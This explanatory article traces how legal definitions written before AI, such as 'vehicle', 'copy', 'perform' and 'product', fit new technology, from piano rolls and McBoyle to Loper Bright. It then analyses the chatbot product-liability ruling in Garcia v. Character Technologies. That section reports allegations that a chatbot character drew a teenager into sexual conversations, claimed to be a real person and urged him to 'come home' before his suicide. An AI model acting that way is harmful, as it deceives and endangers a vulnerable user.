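# How legal definitions written before AI apply to AI systems, and who repairs the gaps

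## How a definition can miss a new technology, and who can repair it

Many laws apply only to things or people that fit a category. US product liability law covers harm from "products", copyright law protects the works of "authors", and a 1996 statute shields websites from lawsuits over information that somebody else provided. Legislators and judges drew these categories with machinery, human writers and message boards in mind, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems often fit them badly. A chatbot, for example, is not obviously a product, an author or "somebody else". Courts, agencies and legislatures are now deciding, one category at a time, whether such systems fit. The problem is much older than AI, and it is easiest to see in a rule that depends on a single word.

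A judge first decides whether the facts fit the statute's definitions, such as whether a thing was a "product" or a person was an "employee", before considering how badly the claimant suffered or who was at fault. If the facts do not fit, the claim under that statute fails, however serious the injury. The claimant may or may not have a claim under another law.

### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers usually explain the problem with an example from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car. Hart then asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes, which share some features with the car and lack others. He called the settled cases the "core" of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its "penumbra".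 A delivery robot might be a modern addition to the penumbra, because it has wheels, a motor and a load but no seat or driver. The rule would clearly miss an athlete who practises the hammer throw on the lawn. The athlete may endanger more people than a car at walking pace, but a hammer is not a vehicle, so the park keeper would need a different rule.

New inventions keep adding to the penumbra, the cases where it is unclear whether a legal term applies. Hart wrote that human ingenuity and nature "continually throw up such variants on the familiar". Logic alone cannot settle whether a toy car, for example, is a vehicle for the purposes of the rule, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

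In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the legal scholars Crootof and Ard argue that most existing law applies to most new technology most of the time, so the idea that law always trails behind technology is mostly wrong. Someone who invents a new device must still follow commercial law when selling it, and still commits a tort by hitting someone with it. Crootof and Ard also point out that new devices often expose uncertainty that was already in the law. A rule banning vehicles from a park, for example, was unclear about toy cars from the day it passed, and remote-controlled toy cars only made more people notice.

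Lon Fuller of Harvard objected to Hart's account in a reply printed alongside it. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that the word "vehicle" decides even the easy cases. He argued that we exclude a noisy car without thinking because it defeats the rule's purpose, whether that is quiet or the safety of people out walking. He then supposed that some local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and asked whether it fell within the core or the penumbra. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never settle a legal outcome by itself. The truck example proves only the weaker claim that a word can fit a thing perfectly and still produce a result that its drafters had no reason to want. Judges still disagree about whether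 they may depart from the word in such cases.

### Three kinds of misfit

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) looked at railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and genetic testing, and found that each raised the same few legal problems. Sometimes a technology needs a law of its own. Sometimes it is unclear how an old rule applies, or the rule's original justification has disappeared. Sometimes a rule covers conduct it shouldn't, or leaves out conduct it should cover. When a definition causes the problem, the mismatch takes three forms.

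A *gap* is a case that a law's purpose seems to cover but its defined words do not clearly reach. Suppose the town banned vehicles to protect walkers, and a drone now carries parcels along the paths at head height. The town wanted to prevent this kind of danger, but the word "vehicle" may not cover something that never touches the ground. Crootof and Ard give a real example from trespass law. Landing a drone on a neighbour's lawn is trespass, but persistently flying it over the lawn may not be, because US courts have not said clearly how far up a landowner's rights go where drones are concerned.

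*Overreach* is the opposite fault, in which a law's words cover something the lawmakers did not mean to cover, as with Fuller's truck. It can be hard to say whether a law overreaches, because that depends on which purpose one assigns to it. Crootof and Ard give the example of a speed limit applied to a self-driving car. If the limit exists because human drivers react slowly, it may make little sense for a machine that reacts faster, but if it exists to save fuel or cut pollution, it makes as much sense as before.

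The remaining form is a *missed exemption*. Suppose the park rule excuses "the driver of an ambulance", and a driverless ambulance comes for a walker with a broken leg. The main definition works, since an ambulance is a vehicle. The fault is in the exemption, whose drafters described the people they wanted to excuse and did not foresee that a machine might do the same job. The practical result resembles overreach, but lawmakers need to repair the exemption rather than the definition, because narrowing "vehicle" to let the ambulance in would also let in many other things.

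Repairing a definition can also make it too broad. If the town redefines "vehicle" as anything that moves under motor power, the new definition will cover both the parcel drone and the electric wheelchair.

### Categories that judges made

A judge has to work with the word "vehicle" because a town council wrote it, but many legal categories are not set by a text in this way. Judges built much of US product liability law case by case, including much of the law on what counts as a "product". Monopoly law starts from a statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, but Congress did not define a monopoly in it. Courts, enforcement agencies and economists developed the tests that identify a monopoly by what a seller could do to prices.

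How far a court can adapt a definition depends on whether it is applying judge-made law (the "common law") or a statute. In *Statutory Interpretation*, a Congressional Research Service guide for US legislators, Brannon (2023) explains that a court applying the common law compares the new facts with earlier decisions and draws on general principles of fairness and public policy. A court applying a statute has to work out what the statute means, and may not simply substitute the policy it would prefer. Crootof and Ard likewise note that US courts have more leeway to weigh practical results under the common law than under a statute. If a state's highest court once held that only physical goods are products, it can later hold otherwise, but it cannot remove a word from a statute. Even under the common law, lower courts must follow higher ones, and a legislature can override judge-made law whenever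 it has the votes.

### Text, purpose and lenity

Judges disagree about how tightly a statute's words bind them. According to Brannon, two theories predominate in the United States. *Purposivists* favour the reading that best advances the legislature's purpose, while *textualists* keep mainly to what the words would ordinarily convey in their context. Both camps see themselves as carrying out the legislature's will, and they share most of their tools, from dictionaries to the record of debates, though they rank them differently. Fuller invented a case that shows the difference. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A judge who followed the literal words would fine the passenger and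 free the man with the blanket, while a judge who followed the statute's purpose would do the reverse. Few textualists would be quite so literal, since they also consider context, but a statute's words and purpose can still favour different readings.

Under the *rule of lenity*, a court settles doubt about a criminal statute's meaning in the defendant's favour. Judges usually apply the rule only when other tools of interpretation have left real doubt. It helps Fuller's man with the blanket, whom the word "sleep" does not clearly cover. It would also help the drone's operator if the park rule carried a jail sentence. A court therefore has less room to close a gap in a criminal law than in a civil one, even when the harm is plain.

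### Four routes to a repair

There are several ways to make the park rule deal with drones. In an *interpretation*, a court or an agency decides whether the existing words cover the new technology. In a *redefinition*, a legislature changes the words of the old category. With a *new duty*, the legislature keeps the old category and writes a separate rule.

| Route | Who starts it | What it needs | Whom it binds |
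|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation by a court | Someone who sues, or a prosecutor | A real dispute that turns on the word | The parties; if an appeals court rules, the courts below it too |
| Interpretation by an agency | The agency, sometimes after a petition | A statute in the agency's charge and, for a binding rule, usually public notice and comment | The people and firms it regulates, unless a court rejects the reading |
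| Redefinition | A legislator with a bill | Enough votes, and usually an executive's signature | Everyone subject to the statute, and the courts and agencies that apply it |
| New duty | A legislator with a bill | The same votes, plus a penalty or remedy of its own | The actors that the new rule names |

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only concrete disputes, so a gap may stay open for years because nobody with a suitable injury has the money or patience to sue. When a court does rule, its decision applies to events that have already happened, whereas a new statute normally governs only what people do after it takes effect. Brannon notes that the courts' reading of a statute is generally final unless the legislature amends the statute.

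Redefining a word and creating a new duty both take a vote, but they have different effects. If the town rewrites "vehicle" to include drones, the existing rules for vehicles will apply to drones too, including the fines, the exemptions and perhaps the keeper's power to tow things away. Only some of these will suit drones. If the town instead orders drone operators to stay thirty metres from walkers, it can fit the duty to the machine, but the operator owes nothing beyond that duty. The meaning of "vehicle" also remains in doubt for the next invention.

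### What *Loper Bright* changed for agencies

For forty years, a 1984 Supreme Court case, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, gave US federal agencies an advantage in interpreting statutes. The case itself concerned a definition. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, which could mean individual pieces of equipment or whole plants. Under the whole-plant reading, a factory could add a dirty boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Environmental Protection Agency chose that reading, and the Court upheld it with a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have chosen.

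The test left agencies free to change how they interpreted a statute. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, a 2026 essay in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, traces how the US health department interpreted the word "sex" in one anti-discrimination provision. The department included gender identity in 2016, withdrew that interpretation in 2020, and restored it in 2024, though Congress had not changed the provision's wording.

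The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when six justices voted to overrule *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that an ambiguity does not grant power to the agency. Every statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress enacts it, and courts must find that meaning themselves. Roberts quoted *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018) on fixed meaning, and in that decision the Court added that new applications may arise as the world changes. "Vehicle" can therefore cover a machine that nobody had built when the rule passed, provided the machine fits what the word meant then.

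Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that some statutes have no single best meaning. A provision may raise a question years later that the Congress that enacted it could not have anticipated, and Kagan thought Congress would want experts to settle it. One of her examples was whether a certain kind of amino acid chain counts as a "protein" under the law that lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate biological products. The majority replied that courts have always handled technical statutes, with information from the parties and the agency. Kagan's argument is strongest for new technology, because that is where Congress is least likely to have already chosen an answer.

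Agencies keep some of their influence. Under the 1944 precedent *Skidmore*, judges may still give weight to an agency's reading to the extent that it persuades them. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* reports that the appeals courts already differ on how much weight to give. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also stand. Congress can also give an agency discretion in the statute itself, by using a flexible word such as "reasonable" or by telling the agency to define a term.

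Even a broad grant of power to define terms has limits. One of the Supreme Court's own examples of such a grant was an exemption from federal wage law for workers who provide "companionship services", as the Labor Department defines "such terms". The department had used that power to stop third-party employers from claiming the exemption. *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright* (Walker and Corcoran, 2026) describes the reasoning of a federal judge, Judge Bush, that none of the terms in the exemption depended on who the employer was, so the department was defining a term that Congress had never given it to define.

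The FDA's experience with laboratory tests shows how an agency repair can now fail. Some laboratories design, make and run their own diagnostic tests. Worried about faulty results, the FDA issued a rule in 2024 that classed these tests as medical "devices," which made them subject to its oversight. Trade associations and test developers sued, and in 2025 a federal district judge struck the rule down nationwide, holding that it contradicted the plain words of the statute. The Trump administration did not appeal. According to the *Yale Journal on Regulation* essay, a court might well have upheld the rule under *Chevron*. The FDA lost even though it had argued, as agencies now must, that its reading of the statute was the best one.

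Agencies still appear to win more often than they lose. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* examined 91 lower-court decisions from the 14 months after the ruling and found that judges accepted the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%. An earlier academic study had put the figure under *Chevron* at 77%. The comparison is rough, since agencies and their opponents may choose to litigate different cases under different rules, and the Center is an advocacy group that favours regulation. The differences within its sample are more informative. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had given them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which the court thought the words were clear. An agency that wants to apply an old word to a new technology is far more likely to win if Congress deliberately gave it discretion.

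Under the separate "major questions" doctrine, courts require clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2000, when it refused to let the FDA regulate tobacco. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a large new industry could expect the same objection.

A court's reading is also harder to undo than an agency's was. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could reinterpret an ambiguous word. Now, as the essay on healthcare law observes, each side has reason to sue quickly so that a court adopts its preferred meaning, which then stands until a higher court disagrees or Congress rewrites the definition.

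## Earlier gaps: player pianos, aircraft, cable television and the first hackers

When a court reads a statute narrowly, the people left unprotected usually have to wait for the legislature to act. In four well-known cases, involving player pianos, a stolen aeroplane, cable television and a dial-up computer service, the wait ranged from one year to more than fourteen.

### Piano rolls

A player piano draws a perforated paper roll over a row of air ducts, and each hole lets in the air that sounds a note. American manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million of these rolls in 1902 and owed composers nothing for them. Copyright law gave the owner of a musical composition the sole right to copy it. The White-Smith publishing company owned two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and sued the Apollo Company for selling rolls that played them.

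On 24 February 1908, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*. Justice William Day defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even skilled roll makers could not read a player-piano roll as a pianist reads a score, so Day treated the roll as part of a machine. He added that the publisher's reading of the law would also cover the cylinders of music boxes, which Congress had long known about and surely had not meant to ban. Lower courts had already ruled the same way on rolls, and Congress had amended the copyright law several times since without correcting them. Day took that silence as a sign of agreement, which implies that the case for leaving a gap open gets stronger the longer a legislature ignores it.

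Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes voted with the others but disliked the result. He thought copyright protected an arrangement of sounds, so anything that mechanically reproduced the arrangement "ought to be held a copy". If the statute was too narrow for that, he thought Congress should widen it.

In the Copyright Act of 4 March 1909, Congress created a new right instead of redefining "copy". Roll makers now needed the composer's permission for the first mechanical version of a song. After that, any other manufacturer could make its own version for two cents a roll. The right covered only music published after the Act took effect, so White-Smith never collected on its two songs.

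### A stolen aeroplane

In 1919 Congress made it a federal crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across a state line. The definition listed cars, trucks, motor wagons and motorcycles, and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". William McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma, and a trial court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine. An aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails, and in 1930 an appeals court held that the definition covered it. One judge dissented, according to *Comment on Recent Decisions*, a law journal note from the time.

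The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *McBoyle v. United States* on 9 March 1931. Holmes, who wrote the opinion, conceded that "vehicle" can include something that travels by air. But in everyday speech the word suggests something that moves on land, as did everything else on the statute's list. He held that a criminal law should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand, even if few thieves read statutes. He also said courts should not stretch a law because "a similar policy applies", or because Congress would probably have used broader words if it had thought of aircraft. In 1908 Holmes had wanted to interpret "copy" according to the purpose of copyright, but that case was a civil dispute about royalties, whereas McBoyle faced prison.

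Holmes pointed out that aeroplanes were already well known when Congress wrote the law in 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the debates.

Congress added "aircraft" to the statute on 24 September 1945, fourteen and a half years after the ruling. The 1945 Act defined the term as "any contrivance now known or hereafter invented" for flight. Senator Pat McCarran had submitted the committee report on the bill only that February, so the work did not take long. Congress may have felt little urgency because it had already closed part of the gap by accident. The National Stolen Property Act of 1934 made it a crime to take stolen goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines, and an aeroplane worth that much would seem to count as "goods", although the Act did not mention aircraft.

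### Cable television

Hills kept many homes around Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia, from receiving television with an ordinary aerial, and the area had no local station until 1957. Fortnightly Corporation put up tall antennas and ran cables to paying households. United Artists Television owned copyrights in films that Fortnightly relayed from television stations, and had not licensed Fortnightly to carry them. The 1909 Copyright Act gave copyright owners the sole right to "perform" such works in public, a word that Congress had chosen before broadcasting existed.

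In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists*, decided on 17 June 1968, the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to one, that cable systems did not "perform" the programs they carried. Earlier courts had decided that broadcasters perform and viewers do not. The majority grouped cable systems with viewers because the systems did little more than help viewers receive a signal. The government's lawyers had suggested a compromise between the two industries, but the majority said that any compromise should come from Congress.

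Cable companies then began bringing in signals from distant cities, which no household aerial could receive. An appeals court held that importing these signals was different and did count as performing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that distinction in *Teleprompter v. Columbia Broadcasting System* in 1974. By then the comparison between a cable company and a viewer had become hard to defend, because cable was doing much more than improving reception in a valley.

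Congress overturned both rulings in the Copyright Act of 19 October 1976. This time it redefined "perform" broadly enough to include a cable system's retransmission. It also let cable companies carry broadcasts without asking each copyright owner, in return for fees that the law set. The Act took effect on 1 January 1978, nine and a half years after *Fortnightly*.

### The Prestel hackers

In the mid-1980s two British journalists, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen, used other people's passwords to get into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. They reached several accounts, including Prince Philip's message box. No statute dealt with breaking into a computer, so prosecutors charged the two men with forgery.

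The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 punished anyone who made a "false instrument" to pass off as genuine. Its recently modernised definition of "instrument" included a disc, tape or other device that recorded or stored information electronically, and the Act covered deceiving a machine as well as a person. The prosecution argued that Gold and Schifreen had made a false instrument inside Prestel's own computer, in the part that briefly held a password while checking it. A jury convicted them in 1986, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. On 21 April 1988 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld that decision. It held that recording or storing information meant keeping it for some appreciable time so that someone could retrieve it later, and the Prestel computer discarded the password almost at once. The judges said that the two men had got in by a trick, which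 was not a crime, and that Parliament could make it one if it wished.

Parliament did so in the Computer Misuse Act, which became law on 29 June 1990 and took effect two months later. The Act created new offences, including unauthorised access to a computer, and did not change the law of forgery.

The old law already covered some hackers. Nicholas Whiteley broke into a network that linked British universities and tampered with files there before the 1990 Act took effect. In February 1991 the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for criminal damage. It held that the property had to be tangible, as a computer disk is, but that the damage could be intangible. For later cases, the 1990 Act had already provided that changing a computer's contents was not criminal damage unless it impaired the physical condition of the computer or its storage.

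### Photographs and wiretaps

Two other disputes were about words in the US Constitution, which no ordinary statute can change. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, decided on 17 March 1884, the statute clearly covered photographs, which Congress had added to the copyright law in 1865. But a printing firm that had copied a photographic portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that Congress had no power to add them. The Constitution lets Congress protect the "writings" of "authors", and the firm said a photograph was neither a writing nor the work of an author. The Supreme Court upheld the copyright. It noted that the first Congress, which included several of the Constitution's framers, had protected maps and charts, so "writings" had never meant only text. Had the printer won, copyright for photographs would have required a constitutional amendment or a later ruling overturning the decision.

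The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and the Supreme Court did not at first apply it to wiretapping. In *Olmstead v. United States*, on 4 June 1928, the Court held, five to four, that federal agents had not searched anything when they tapped a Seattle bootlegger's telephone lines, because they had not entered his property or taken any object. Chief Justice William Howard Taft noted that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute. Congress restricted the interception of calls in 1934, but that law did not cover every kind of eavesdropping. In 1942 the Court held that agents could listen through an office wall to a man speaking into his telephone, because they had not intercepted anything on the wire.

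The Court abandoned *Olmstead*'s reasoning after thirty-nine years, in *Katz v. United States* (18 December 1967). FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a telephone box, and the Court held that this was a search even though nothing had entered the box. The 1934 law had added statutory protection in the meantime, but only the Court could change what "search" meant in the Constitution.

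### Why some answers took a year and others decades

| Ruling | Disputed word | Answer | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *White-Smith*, February 1908 | "copy" | Copyright Act, March 1909 | 1 year |
| *Gold and Schifreen*, April 1988 | "instrument" | Computer Misuse Act, June 1990 | 2 years 2 months |
| *Fortnightly*, June 1968 | "perform" | Copyright Act, October 1976 | 8 years 4 months |
| *McBoyle*, March 1931 | "vehicle" | Amendment, September 1945 | 14 years 6 months |
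| *Olmstead*, June 1928 | "search" | *Katz*, December 1967 | 39 years 6 months |

Congress responded quickly to the composers' defeat partly because it was already rewriting the whole copyright law. The composers were also well organised. The operetta composer Victor Herbert filed a brief in the Supreme Court on the publisher's side, and several makers of rolls and instruments filed on the other. The roll makers also had reasons to accept a deal. One large firm, the Aeolian Company, had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers in case composers won the right to control rolls, and the two-cent licence protected its smaller rivals from a monopoly. Similarly, a large telecommunications bill already moving through Congress helped it respond within nine months to a 1995 New York ruling against the online service Prodigy.

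Cable television also had organised industries on both sides and a copyright revision that officials had begun in 1955, but the answer took eight years. Cable became one of the revision's hardest disputes and delayed the bill that was supposed to settle it. *Fortnightly* let cable companies carry programmes without paying copyright owners, so they could wait. But the roll makers had the same advantage in 1908, so this can't fully explain the delay.

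Britain's hacking law had a different kind of help, from the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. The Commission published a discussion paper on computer misuse a few months after the Lords ruled and a final report in October 1989. Michael Colvin, a backbench member of Parliament, then introduced the bill. Bennett Moses argues that somebody has to watch for mismatches between law and technology, because careful drafting and flexible agencies and courts cannot ensure that a legislature passes the laws a new situation needs. She suggests that scholars or law reform bodies, public or private, could do this. Aircraft owners seem to have had no comparable sponsor. State theft laws still protected them, and the 1934 Act probably covered the most expensive aircraft.

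The intervals also depend on where the count begins. A federal judge in Massachusetts had ruled in 1888 that piano rolls were not copies, so composers actually waited twenty-one years. The hacking interval doubles to about five years if it is counted from the arrests in 1985 instead of the final appeal.

Lawyers remember these cases because a high court gave a striking answer and, in most of them, somebody later reversed it. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often old wording fails to fit new technology, or how often legislatures respond. Scholars who count every override of a court ruling can better estimate the legislative response. Many successful interpretations attracted little notice. White-Smith's lawyer cited one, a 1903 decision that a motion picture was a "photograph" under the copyright law. Bennett Moses gives another from the rules of evidence, which admitted a business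 record only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrote their records, so a printout failed the test, and many courts changed the rule to admit it.

### Writing rules for machines nobody has built

A legislature that has lost years because a law was worded too narrowly may try to write the next one so that it cannot go out of date. The 1945 Act tried to do this with the phrase "now known or hereafter invented". Bennett Moses doubts that drafting alone can succeed, and uses car brakes to show why. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favours one technology. A law that requires cars to stop within a certain distance treats all existing brakes fairly, but it would ban a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. The only wording certain to cover every invention would be something like a duty to preserve human life,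 which is too vague for a carmaker to follow.

Some gaps are easier to excuse because no drafter could have foreseen them. A careful drafter in 1919 could have listed aircraft, but nobody writing a custody law in 1800 could have guessed that "mother" would become ambiguous once one woman could bear another's genetic child. Bennett Moses takes this distinction from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that no definition, however careful, can rule out every future doubt. She therefore trusts institutions more than wording. In her view, legislatures should set broad goals, expert agencies should keep the details current, and judges should read rules in light of their purpose. She was writing in 2007, when she could count on *Chevron* to let US agencies settle ambiguities quickly. *McBoyle* is also a reason for caution about reading rules by their purpose, since the reading that best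 served the aim of the 1919 Act would have sent a man to prison without fair warning.

A repair written for one machine can also become outdated. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which people then did on tape. Most copying soon moved to the internet, where the Act had almost no effect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats such results as typical and argues that the general tools of the common law handle new technology better than special statutes, which it calls brittle. The 1992 Act supports the point about brittleness. But judge-made law could not have protected the composers in 1908 because, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed, copyright protection in the United States was "wholly statutory".

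The cable provisions of 1976 were tested when companies began sending broadcast television over the internet. One company, ivi, claimed the fixed-fee licence that Congress had created for cable systems, but in 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held that internet services did not qualify. Another, Aereo, assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and argued that the subscriber, not the company, was performing the programmes. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three, largely because it closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had meant to cover. Under the two rulings, an internet service could infringe copyright because it resembled a cable system and still be unable to buy the cable licence.

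## Is a chatbot a product? How US courts have answered

People harmed by a chatbot may not have to wait for a legislature, as the composers of 1908 did, because product liability is largely judge-made law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida extended it to a chatbot app, at least provisionally, by letting a mother sue the app's makers.

The label "product" matters because of *strict liability*. If a new water heater bursts and scalds its owner, the owner must prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the heater was sound but a plumber installed it badly, the claim is about a service, and the owner must prove negligence, meaning that the plumber owed a duty of care and did not do what a reasonably careful plumber would have done. To prove negligence against an AI company, a plaintiff must show what its engineers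 and managers knew or should have known, largely from documents that the company holds.

Strict liability also applies to more plaintiffs and defendants. In Florida, a bystander can sue if a defective product foreseeably injures them, and firms that lease out products can be liable as well as those that make or sell them.

The advantage is smaller when a suit alleges a *design defect*, a flaw in how the maker planned the product, as most chatbot suits do. In many states, the test is whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

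### Mushrooms and flight charts

Courts often start with section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published this summary of the common law in 1998, and it binds a court only if that court adopts it. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as buildings and electricity, count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough. Services do not count, even when sold commercially.

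A chatbot is not tangible, so a plaintiff has to argue that it is analogous to a tangible product. It resembles a mass-produced appliance in that a company releases the same software to millions of people, often through an app store, and they can't inspect it for faults. But it looks more like a service because the software usually runs on the company's own computers, the company can change it overnight, and it composes each answer for one person.

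Another problem is that a chatbot supplies words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. A federal appeals court in California held that the physical book might be a product but the ideas in it were not. The judges worried that strict liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

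In a 1981 decision about a plane crash near Las Vegas, the same court had accepted that a printed aeronautical chart could be a defective product. Jeppesen, the chart's maker, turned government data into diagrams that pilots could read at a glance. The chart's words and figures were correct, but the drawing was misleading because two views of the approach appeared to share a scale, although one covered fifteen miles and the other three. In *Winter* the judges compared charts like this to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that failed to do what its maker designed it to do might also be a product.

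A chatbot fits either comparison. When somebody asks it which mushrooms are safe, the answer is something like a page of the encyclopedia, but it comes from an instrument that the company built to produce such answers on demand.

### The facts of *Garcia*

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The case was at the pleading stage, so Conway had to assume that Garcia's account was true.

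Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character A.I. in April 2023. The app lets people chat with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities, among others, and he mostly chose characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the exchanges became romantic and sexual. According to his mother, he was not mature enough to understand that Daenerys, the character he loved, was not real. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who knew nothing about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause.

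His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The reply urged him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

### Design on one side, expression on the other

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and that product liability law does not cover ideas or words anyway. Florida's Supreme Court had adopted an older Restatement section, 402A, which gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the term. When asked to extend strict liability, that court considers the doctrine's purpose and what other states have done. Conway took the same approach and cited section 19 only in a footnote.

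Courts elsewhere had disagreed. Some had refused to treat the content of the video game *Mortal Kombat* or the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* as a product when parents blamed it for a death. Trial courts had split over social media. One California judge called Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state looked at each disputed feature separately and let some product claims continue. In Florida, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the driver's app was distracting. The trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a fault in the app and not the ideas it conveyed.

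Conway applied that distinction to Garcia's allegations. Some concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned the way the company had built the app:

- It did not confirm users' ages.
- It gave users no way to report a problem.
- It did not let them exclude indecent material.
- Its characters had human mannerisms. They stuttered, displayed the dots that suggest somebody is typing, and often insisted that they were real people.

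She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expression within it. She wrote that the conversations may have been what finally harmed Sewell, but that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

That sentence carries much of the ruling, and I think it is the weakest part of it.

A publisher's decision to print a book also makes any harm from its ideas possible, yet the court in *Winter* did not allow strict liability for those ideas. The Lyft decision is an imperfect guide too, because an app can distract a driver regardless of what its words mean. Conway also cited a 2024 recommendation in which a magistrate judge treated the dating app Grindr's lack of age detection as a design choice, but that case ended before the district judge had adopted the recommendation.

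Her feature-by-feature method still has an advantage over a single label for the whole app, because it lets a court treat a complaint about a missing age check differently from one about an offensive sentence. Garcia had criticised the defendants' "all or nothing" approach, arguing that something can be partly a product and partly a service.

### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia also sued Google, which had never sold the app. Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google before leaving in 2021. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product, and adding the component made the product defective and caused the harm.

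Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have worked without the specialised chips Google supplied through its cloud service. Conway said these allegations, if true, were enough to treat Google as a component maker. Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly, would not have been enough by itself. She contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a company in an earlier case, which had only worked with the carmaker Saturn on seat design.

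She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, since its own researchers had allegedly warned about the dangers of such models. Google strongly disagreed. A spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the companies were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app.

The component ruling could matter well beyond Google, because many chatbot apps run on a model that another company built. But a developer that only sells general access to its model would have a better defence than Google had on the facts alleged here.

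### Whether the output was speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim. They relied on users' right to receive the characters' words, not on any right of the chatbot. Conway allowed them to raise the users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men in challenging a law against selling beer to them.

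Conway then asked whether the output was speech, which in her view had to express something. The defendants compared the chatbot's characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech. Conway replied that they had to show how the two were alike, and had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that generates a chatbot's text.)

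Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett suggested that an algorithm that removes posts according to its owner's instructions may carry out the owner's expressive choice. She was less sure about a company that lets an AI tool decide what to remove, since no human may have chosen which viewpoint to exclude. Conway thought Character A.I.'s output was more like the AI tool's decisions, and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage.

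Conway left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though many reports treated her decision as a ruling that they have none. The company could have raised the question again with evidence about how people design the characters and train the model. A defendant could also argue that users' right to receive information does not depend on whether a human chose each word.

### A ruling without a trial

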